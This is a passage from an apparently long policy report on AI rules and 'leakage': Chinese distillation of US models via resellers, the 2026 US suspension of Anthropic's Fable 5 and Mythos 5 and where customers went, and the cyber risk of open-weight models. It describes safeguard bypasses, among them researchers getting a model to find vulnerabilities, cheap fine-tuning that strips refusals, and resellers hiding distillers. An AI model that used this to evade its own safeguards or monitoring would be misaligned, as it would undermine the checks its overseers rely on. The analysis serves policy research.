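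The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September. The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say the companies used resellers, among several other routes, to get past regional bans and hide their identity.

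Some details in the agencies' account don't fit together. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems are a reason not to rely on any single item in the list, but they do not refute the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported from their own records. Outsiders also cannot check the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, because it is a judgement about the inner workings of six companies.

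*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington is inconsistent in calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing and a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American outputs. This is a strong point about who has been wronged, but it has less bearing on risk, because a capable model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not its developer had a right to the training data.

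The developers would want Claude's answers with or without a regional ban, and could get them more easily without one, so much of this training is not leakage in the strict sense. The ban may reduce distillation by making it slower and less reliable, while also making the remaining distillation harder to trace. Qian adds that the government and Anthropic both treat the intermediaries as something a few laboratories built for distillation, when those laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger market.

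Still, resale could do the most lasting damage through distillation. Any harm from an ordinary request happens once, but an answer used as training data helps improve a model outside the rule's reach, making it more capable for everyone who later moves to it. In the formula, today's leaked use raises h for future leakage, an effect that a single year's leakage rate omits.

### Signs that enforcement matters

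The low prices suggest that enforcement has so far been weak, but they exaggerate how weak. If a reseller charges 10% of the official price and only half of the requests reach the model the customer ordered, the customer pays 20% of the official price for each request that does, and also gives up privacy and reliability. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. IANS reports that resellers have had to adopt more elaborate tactics as the American companies tightened their controls. Qian sees a cycle in which every new check creates a business that defeats it. But she accepts that the checks raise costs, and a business that must stay small and keep replacing its accounts can't easily serve a large company that needs a dependable supply.

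The ownership rule probably works best against firms of that kind, because a multinational with auditors and American customers has far more to lose from buying on the grey market than a student does.

The three agencies want American developers to watch for accounts whose use is far out of proportion to their subscription, to share information with each other and with cloud companies, and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing information would help because no single company sees the whole pattern, and Team Cymru has already given the relays' addresses to the affected providers. Worsening answers is riskier because a relay mixes a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers. A developer that misjudges the traffic could give bad code or bad medical advice to people who don't know they are under suspicion.

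A White House memorandum of 23 April also previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign firms accountable, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Washington already has the legal tools to go after the resellers. A seller in Haidian is as hard for an American court to reach as the Czech owner of XVideos. But the trade depends on accounts and servers outside China, and the cluster that Team Cymru examined was in the United States, where investigators can go to the hosting companies. They would have to do this many times, because the relays are on more than 450 networks.

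If the resale market closed, its customers would largely switch to Chinese models, since most of them want help with programming and good Chinese models are available to them. Chinese developers would lose a source of training data. The customers' code would be safer from resellers, though not from the company whose model they used next. The effect on the few customers with harmful aims is less clear, because they would lose access to the stronger model but Anthropic's filters would no longer check their requests.

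## American limits on frontier models in 2026 and what customers did

In June 2026, when the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models, commentators predicted that Western customers would switch to Chinese models. Unlike ChatGPT users in Italy in 2023, these customers had many alternatives.

### What the government restricted

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

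Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The letter left American customers free to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Customers could not regain access with a VPN because the models were off in every country. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, some would probably have posed as Americans.

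The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

| Model | Restriction | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export licence requirement, 12–30 June | Nobody until 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement, 12–30 June, eased on 26 June | Nobody at first, then some American organisations |
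| GPT-5.6 | Government request | Selected partners from 26 June |

OpenAI planned the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

All of Anthropic's models except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some press accounts exaggerated the restriction. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), for example, said that Anthropic had to halt its activities for two weeks. Mythos 5 was unavailable to everyone for that long, until a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations. Fable 5 customers waited 19 days, until a letter of 30 June ended the requirement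 for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One provision lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it demand a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Treating access to a model as an export was new, since the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects to this treatment, because a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code.

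A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government dropped the requirement. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that the restrictions had been a step towards general standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic gave other models the same task and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, an attacker would have lost almost nothing by switching to one of those models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter contained no details of the government's concern to weigh against it.

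The restriction may also have made models safer after it ended. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such bypasses are. If this leads other developers to fix flaws in their own models, it will be negative leakage.

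### Programmers who lost Fable 5

The most direct evidence on customers comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua used public pull requests on GitHub to follow 297 programmers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped.

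Before the suspension, 82% of these programmers' Claude-labelled pull requests were labelled Fable 5, while during it 75% were labelled Opus 4.8. Programmers who switched between these models stayed with Anthropic, which could still monitor their use, so the switch was not leakage.

The labels appear only on work done with Claude, so they cannot show who switched to another company's model. Claude-labelled work made up 6.7% of the programmers' pull requests before Fable 5 came out, 16.5% while it was available, and 6.7% again during the suspension. The simplest explanation is that people tried the new model intensively for three days and then went back to their usual habits, but some may have switched to a competitor.

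Fable 5 accounted for about 13.6% of all the programmers' pull requests before the suspension (82.3% of 16.5%) and almost none during it. Other labelled Claude work rose from 2.9% to 6.6%, which replaced 3.7 of the lost 13.5 percentage points and left 9.8 unexplained. The leakage rate was roughly 72% if all the unexplained work moved to other companies' models, and zero if the programmers did it without AI or with Claude but without a label.

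The programmers had little reason to leave. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). This is a weak measure of quality, because the programmers accepted nearly all of their own changes without anyone else's approval, but it suggests that they found Opus 4.8 good enough for their work.

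When Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their labelled pull requests named it. That figure is too low, because a third of the labelled pull requests in this period named no model, most of them from a single programmer. Among those that did name a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 and had just released another model, Sonnet 5. Either change could have kept people from going back to Fable 5 without sending them to a competitor.

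### Traffic on two marketplaces

OpenRouter and Vercel sell access to models from many companies, so they can see customers move between providers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, uses OpenRouter's daily data to argue that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table groups the post's figures for June.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
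|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The combined share of the five Chinese companies fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. This fits the simpler explanation that many people who already used Chinese models tried the newest one. The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong. According to the post's own daily figures, Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of traffic.

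Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week of June to 5.63 trillion in the last. Traffic in that last week was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

The daily figures help separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's release. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, less than usual. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when the company announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it published the weights. If the loss of Fable 5 alone had been enough to send people to Z.ai, some of the increase should have come on Monday. However, many customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 may have had no interest in GLM-5.1, an older model.

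Token counts can understate moves to OpenAI. The post reports that GPT-5.5 uses about 16,000 tokens where Opus 4.8 uses 41,000, so if a customer moved all their work from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI would gain less than half the tokens Anthropic lost. GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000, so token counts barely distort moves from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2.

Vercel's customers as a group kept using Anthropic's models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of tokens at 32% in June, and Host Hunters reports the same share for May. Total volume grew by 29%, so Anthropic's must have grown by about as much. Anthropic's share of spending slipped from 65% to 61%, while OpenAI's rose from 13% to 16% even though its share of tokens fell. Some expensive work may therefore have moved to OpenAI. That would be leakage under the definitions used here, but to a company that the American government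 can easily reach.

Vercel also has the best evidence of trial use. In the two weeks after GLM-5.2's release, the number of customers using it grew much faster than the number of tokens they sent. Many were evidently trying the model on a small scale and had not moved their main work to it.

### Why open-weight use was rising

Open-weight models were gaining share well before 12 June, mainly because they are cheap. Their share of tokens on Vercel rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, although they accounted for less than 4% of spending. DeepSeek's use there was already surging in May. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers' models rose from about 2% of use in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) attributes this to customers choosing cheaper models for easier tasks.

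Companies also cited cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Kitson adds that Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese models to cut costs while expanding what their products could do. These accounts explain a steady rise in the use of such models, which would have continued even without the suspension.

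New releases explain the sudden jumps better. Tunguz, writing shortly before the restriction, found that users tested each cluster of new open models on a large scale, and traffic then settled at a higher level than before. *Quantitative Analysis* cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. That jump was bigger than Z.ai's on OpenRouter and happened without an American suspension.

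GLM-5.2 would have attracted attention even without the suspension. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it came third in a test of business documents, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But the suspension temporarily removed the leader, and newspapers covered the two events together. The order may have made the launch more successful, and subtracting a normal launch from the total would not measure that effect.

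Use of open models can also grow without use of closed models falling. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of both kinds on OpenRouter rose after R1's release, and that open models' share increased.

### Fear of the next restriction

Customers may also want suppliers that the US government cannot cut off. A few days into the suspension, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move towards models from their own countries, though it noted that Europe had no real equivalent. PYMNTS reported in July that the restrictions were increasing companies' interest in open models, but gave no figures for how many had moved.

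Anthropic warned investors that similar government actions could happen again and damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning comes from a share prospectus, where companies list anything that might go wrong, so it is not evidence that customers left.

Fear of another suspension could nevertheless matter more in the long run than the 19 days without Fable 5. It can affect companies that never used the model and last after a restriction ends. A cautious company can stay with Anthropic while keeping a second model ready and sending it a small amount of work. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes one observer who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". Such preparations would barely show up in traffic figures now, but customers would already have tested a substitute,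 so the next suspension could cause much faster leakage.

### How much use leaked

No study gives a leakage rate for the suspension. The rough range of 0–72% from Hua's data covers only the labelled work of a few hundred early adopters who publish their code. Marketplace totals cannot narrow that range because Fable 5 was too new. After four days on Vercel, it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share on OpenRouter at the end of June was 8% below its level in the week before Fable 5's release and 15% below its peak. If Fable 5 had been as popular on OpenRouter as on Vercel, a drop of that size could mean either that most of its use went to other companies or that cheaper models were gaining customers who had never used it.

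Most customers probably waited or used Opus 4.8 rather than moving to less supervised models, given how the programmers in Hua's study behaved and how well Anthropic held up on Vercel. GLM-5.2's rapid growth and Anthropic's smaller share of OpenRouter traffic are evidence that the limits did drive customers to such models, but the timing, the low prices and the flat Chinese share weaken that case. However, the suspension was short and covered only one company's newest models, and its older ones could do most of the same work. Customers would have had a much stronger reason to leave if the government had withdrawn every Claude model for a year.

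These estimates also describe ordinary customers, while the order was about cyberattacks. The few people seeking help with an attack could have switched without visibly changing the totals.

### A comparison that could settle it

OpenRouter or Vercel could estimate the leakage rate from their existing records. They would compare customers who used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar customers who did not, and track each customer's use of every provider for several months. The two groups would need to have been equally quick to try earlier models, because customers who were quick to try Fable 5 will also be quick to try GLM-5.2.

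Suppose the Fable 5 users lost 100 units of use, and their use of other companies' models grew by 50 units. If use of those models grew by 30 units in a comparison group of the same size, the suspension caused only 20 units of the increase, so the leakage rate was 20%. Without the comparison group, an analyst would have reported 50%.

This method would miss the effect of fear, since customers in both groups read the same news. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would help, because both lost the models for the same 19 days but the order singled out foreigners. If foreigners and Americans had been moving to non-American models at the same pace before June and foreigners then moved faster, that would suggest foreigners feared another order. The difference would probably understate the effect of fear, since Americans had also seen Anthropic switch off its best model overnight. The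 comparison would also leave out companies that downloaded a model and ran it themselves, which are likely to include those most worried about depending on an American supplier.

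## Open-weight models as a destination: capability, safeguards and harm

When someone leaves a restricted AI provider for an open-weight model, they lose some capability, which reduces the harm they can do, but they also escape the provider's safeguards, which increases it. The net effect depends on what they want to do and how well the provider was preventing it.

For a given harmful task, let k be the usefulness of the open-weight model as a fraction of the usefulness of the restricted model with its safeguards switched off. Let p be the share of potential harm that the restricted provider prevented before the rule, counting its filters, monitoring and account bans together. If nothing holds the user back at the destination, relative harm is

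r = k / (1 − p)

The table shows r for some made-up values.

| Usefulness of the open-weight model (k) | Old provider prevented 20% of harm | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 9 |

Attackers who leave a well-guarded model mainly escape supervision, whereas those who leave a poorly guarded one had little supervision to escape and mainly lose capability. Withdrawing a well-guarded model therefore risks more harm from leakage than making careless providers add safeguards. The American order of June 2026 withdrew a model with strong safeguards, though most of its customers seem to have stayed with Anthropic.

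### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the public release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a general index of ability to the day a major open-weight model with that score became downloadable. On 4 November 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

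These figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Ergo matched the score Fable 5 had reached in June, and K3.1 Pro exceeded it. Less than five months after the American government cut off access to Fable 5, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that scored higher on this index. But the index measures general ability, and the government's order was about cyberattacks.

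The gap is longer on cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
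| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber tasks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

The last row comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap may have narrowed and then stopped narrowing, but AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these figures don't show whether it did. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not soon repeat the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

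A lag of a few months can matter a good deal when models improve quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

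According to AISI, the gap also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses using the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. A rule that keeps a dangerous skill out of closed models may likewise have an effect for only a few months, until open-weight models have that skill.

### Half an attack and a whole one

Estimating k is harder than estimating the gap in months. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. They measured how far it got in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web pages' code and tested whether it could exploit them to execute arbitrary code on the target.

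| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Complete network attacks, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 0.15 |
| Browser flaws that gave full control, of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |

Any of these ratios could serve as k, depending on how the harm occurs. A partly completed attack is of little use to a criminal who can't finish it, but it could save a skilled hacker days of work. For simpler crimes, such as writing scam messages, much older models are good enough, so k is probably close to 1.

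The American models ran with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards on and attempted the attacks anyway. The comparison is therefore a fair way to estimate k, but it can't be used to estimate p. Ordinary customers of the American companies would have met filters that the testers did not, so for them the gap in practical usefulness could be much smaller, or could even favour Kimi K3.

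Low prices also make up for some of the lost capability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI calculated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If a model completes the attack in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, nine runs give it a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁹), about the same as a single run by one of the best closed models.

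In a real network, though, failed attempts can alert defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success also came from just ten attempts, so its true success rate could be far from 10%.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the clearest example so far of a developer trying to make an open-weight model less dangerous before release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company had not intended to teach this skill, which came from security material in the general training data and security exercises among the training tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

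Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% on the same test.

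The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The released model is still far better at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, for which Moonshot reported no such removal.

This was probably close to what one should expect, because exploiting a flaw requires a detailed understanding of how programs work, which is also what programmers pay for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Removing much more of the hacking skill might also make the model worse at programming. Filtering could achieve more in fields where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with what ordinary users need.

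Filtering has one advantage over other safeguards because users can't switch it off. To undo it, someone would have to teach the model the missing material, which takes data, skill and computing power. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much of each is needed. The amounts matter because one person who restored the missing capability could publish the resulting model for everyone else.

### Safeguards that do not survive a download

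The safeguards in most open-weight models rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove such safeguards. In AISI's later tests of open-weight models on cyber tasks, refusals were only a minor obstacle even without retraining. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused, but usually not for long.

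*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that retraining can also remove refusals from closed models if the developer lets customers adapt them. In one experiment it cites, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. This weakens the case for treating the removal of refusals as a problem specific to open-weight models. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the data customers use for retraining, close their accounts or withdraw the feature, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer.

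Developers cannot recall open weights once they are released, and this matters most when someone discovers a new problem. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter, the filter applied to every customer. If someone finds a problem in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can fix its own service and publish a new version, but people who want the old version can keep it.

Licences are a weak substitute for safeguards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. They conclude that developers should decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety, with only partial access to the more dangerous ones. Developers have to make that decision before release, when they know least about what people will do with the model.

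### Who can run a large model

Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists K3.1 Pro as having 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a high-end gaming graphics card has. Few individuals own equipment with that much memory. Others can use a smaller model, rent computers from a cloud company, or pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers.

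These obstacles mostly reduce the amount of leaked use and have less effect on relative harm. People who can't get the model to run give up or choose another destination, and those who succeed get the same model as everyone else. The people who succeed may be more skilled than average, so the remaining use could be more harmful per unit even as the total amount of use falls.

Hosting has made the obstacles to using open-weight models much smaller. A customer of a host needs no special hardware and little more skill than a customer of Anthropic. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). But a host can see what its customers do, which someone looking for privacy may not want.

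### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that an open-weight model adds beyond what other tools already allow. Unlike relative harm, it compares what happens if a developer publishes a model with what happens if the developer doesn't.

According to Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which was already available, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. If Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro with the security material, the best score among these open-weight models would have risen to 90.5%. The released version scored 81%, so the best score stayed at 85.7%. By this rough calculation, removing the material eliminated K3.1 Pro's whole marginal contribution on this test, although the model can still exploit four out of five flaws.

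The same figures show the limits of one developer acting alone. Moonshot cut its own model's score by 9.5 points, but the best score available to an attacker was only 4.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, because DeepSeek's model offset about half of the reduction. Dirtier, unregulated producers have a similar effect in carbon markets, but they do so by increasing their output, whereas an attacker needs only a copy of DeepSeek's existing model file.

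One test can't cover everything that makes a model useful for an attack. For example, K3.1 Pro might still add to what attackers can do if it is better than V4.1-Flash at planning long operations.

The choice of baseline can also make a model look safer than it is. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it remains less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models come with filters and account bans, and an attacker who can't get them to help gains a great deal from a slightly weaker model that will. The right baseline is the capability attackers could actually use, including through resold access and by getting past filters.

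If each developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, every release may appear to add little risk while the total grows quickly. Kimi K3 scored 33% in the summer, and by early November anyone could download two models that scored above 80%. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would show the growth but would also attribute to the latest developer harm that earlier releases had already made possible.

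Open weights also help defenders, and a full account of the harm would subtract that benefit. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion into its own systems is a real example of defensive use. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly organisations fix the flaws they find, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired copy of a program.

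### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

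This is evidence that attackers use both of the destinations that matter most here, but not that they went there because of a restriction. Low prices appeal to criminals as well as to companies like Coinbase, and if an attacker never had an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, their use of another model counts as unreached use rather than leakage.

The finding also suggests that marginal risk has so far come more from the number of attacks than from new kinds of attack. If so, how far open-weight models trail the frontier may matter less than their price, because a model that is months behind can still carry out a familiar attack. And if ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, harm per unit of leaked use depends heavily on whether victims take them. A government could reduce that harm by getting hospitals and small companies to install updates promptly, wherever the attackers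 get their models.

### American measures against Chinese models

The United States could try to close this route by restricting Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

Narrower measures would reach some users. If the American government refused to buy products built on Chinese models, its suppliers would have to replace those models. Putting a Chinese developer on a trade blacklist would make American companies wary of dealing with it, and requiring companies to disclose which models their products use would let customers avoid Chinese ones. These measures work on organisations that obey American law, but an attacker who has already downloaded the weights can ignore them. They may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the fear of hidden flaws in foreign software.

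A ban on only Chinese models would do little about misuse, even if everyone obeyed it. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, so it would be a reasonable replacement for American companies and American criminals alike. Ergo's weights, like Moonshot's, can't be recalled. A rule aimed at misuse would have to depend on a model's capabilities and how its developer has prepared it, not on the developer's nationality.

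Limits on chips act earlier, by making it harder for Chinese developers to train the next model, but they leak too. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and notes that DeepSeek built R1 despite the export restrictions. This doesn't prove that the limits fail, because without them the gap might be shorter than three months.

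China's own rules could have more effect. In October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. If the final rules treat publishing a model's weights as an export, they would bind Chinese developers before release, which is the only time a rule can keep a model from spreading. They would also cover some of the AI use that American rules push beyond American regulators' control.

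### Out of sight, or on somebody's servers

Critics of restrictions on open weights argue that they would push use to places where regulators can't see it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares several policies. It predicts that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, demand will move to informal channels and foreign providers. If they also subsidise access to monitored cloud services, more users will stay where they can be audited, although those who want to avoid oversight will still leave. The paper argues instead for letting weights circulate and building checks into the chips that run them.

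Its evidence for hidden use comes largely from other settings. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, for example, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around their employers' rules, often with ordinary commercial chatbots, but not how many would secretly run an open-weight model if the law forbade it, when penalties would be heavier and the hardware harder to obtain.

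The argument about people without alternatives is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, according to research the paper cites, and many organisations elsewhere depend on models that others have trained. If they lost access to open weights, they would have to choose between foreign services and unofficial copies. Some would choose the copies, and since most of these users would be harmless, ending their lawful access would not have reduced any risk.

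The reply to the critics is that much open-weight use can currently be monitored. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models while they run, and judged that major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and keep records. Hosts can also screen requests with filters that are separate from the model, so the filters keep working even after someone has retrained the model to stop refusing.

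Ansari also says that the methods work well only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very capable. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and they lose their effectiveness when someone uses their own hardware. A cloud company that rents out bare computers may know the customer's name without knowing what the customer asks the model.

Both sides are therefore right about different models. K3.1 Pro needs equipment that most people have to rent, so rules for hosts and cloud companies could reach a large part of its use. They would not reach a small model that runs on a user's own laptop. Developers keep fitting more capability into smaller models, so a dangerous skill might first appear in a closed model, reach a large open-weight one some months later, and eventually run on a personal computer. Rules for hosts would therefore delay the skill's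 spread even after large open-weight models had caught up with closed ones.

Hosts also compete across borders. If one country made its hosts check customers and filter requests, some customers would move to hosts elsewhere, and the loss of control would resemble what happens when customers switch between closed providers. Most ordinary customers would have little reason to move if the checks were light and the price stayed the same.

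The share of use that hosts handle would then overstate how much harm such a rule could prevent. Suppose that 90% of open-weight use runs through hosts, but the other 10%, on private hardware, causes half of the harm. If the rule halved the harm at hosts and nobody moved, total harm would fall by 25%. If customers who cause a fifth of the harm at hosts moved to private hardware and did as much harm there, and the rule halved the rest of the harm at hosts, total harm would fall by 20%.

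## The EU AI Act: rules that reach foreign providers

A government can stop customers from using foreign companies to escape its rules if the rules also bind those companies. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, is written to bind foreign companies.

### How a foreign company comes under the Act
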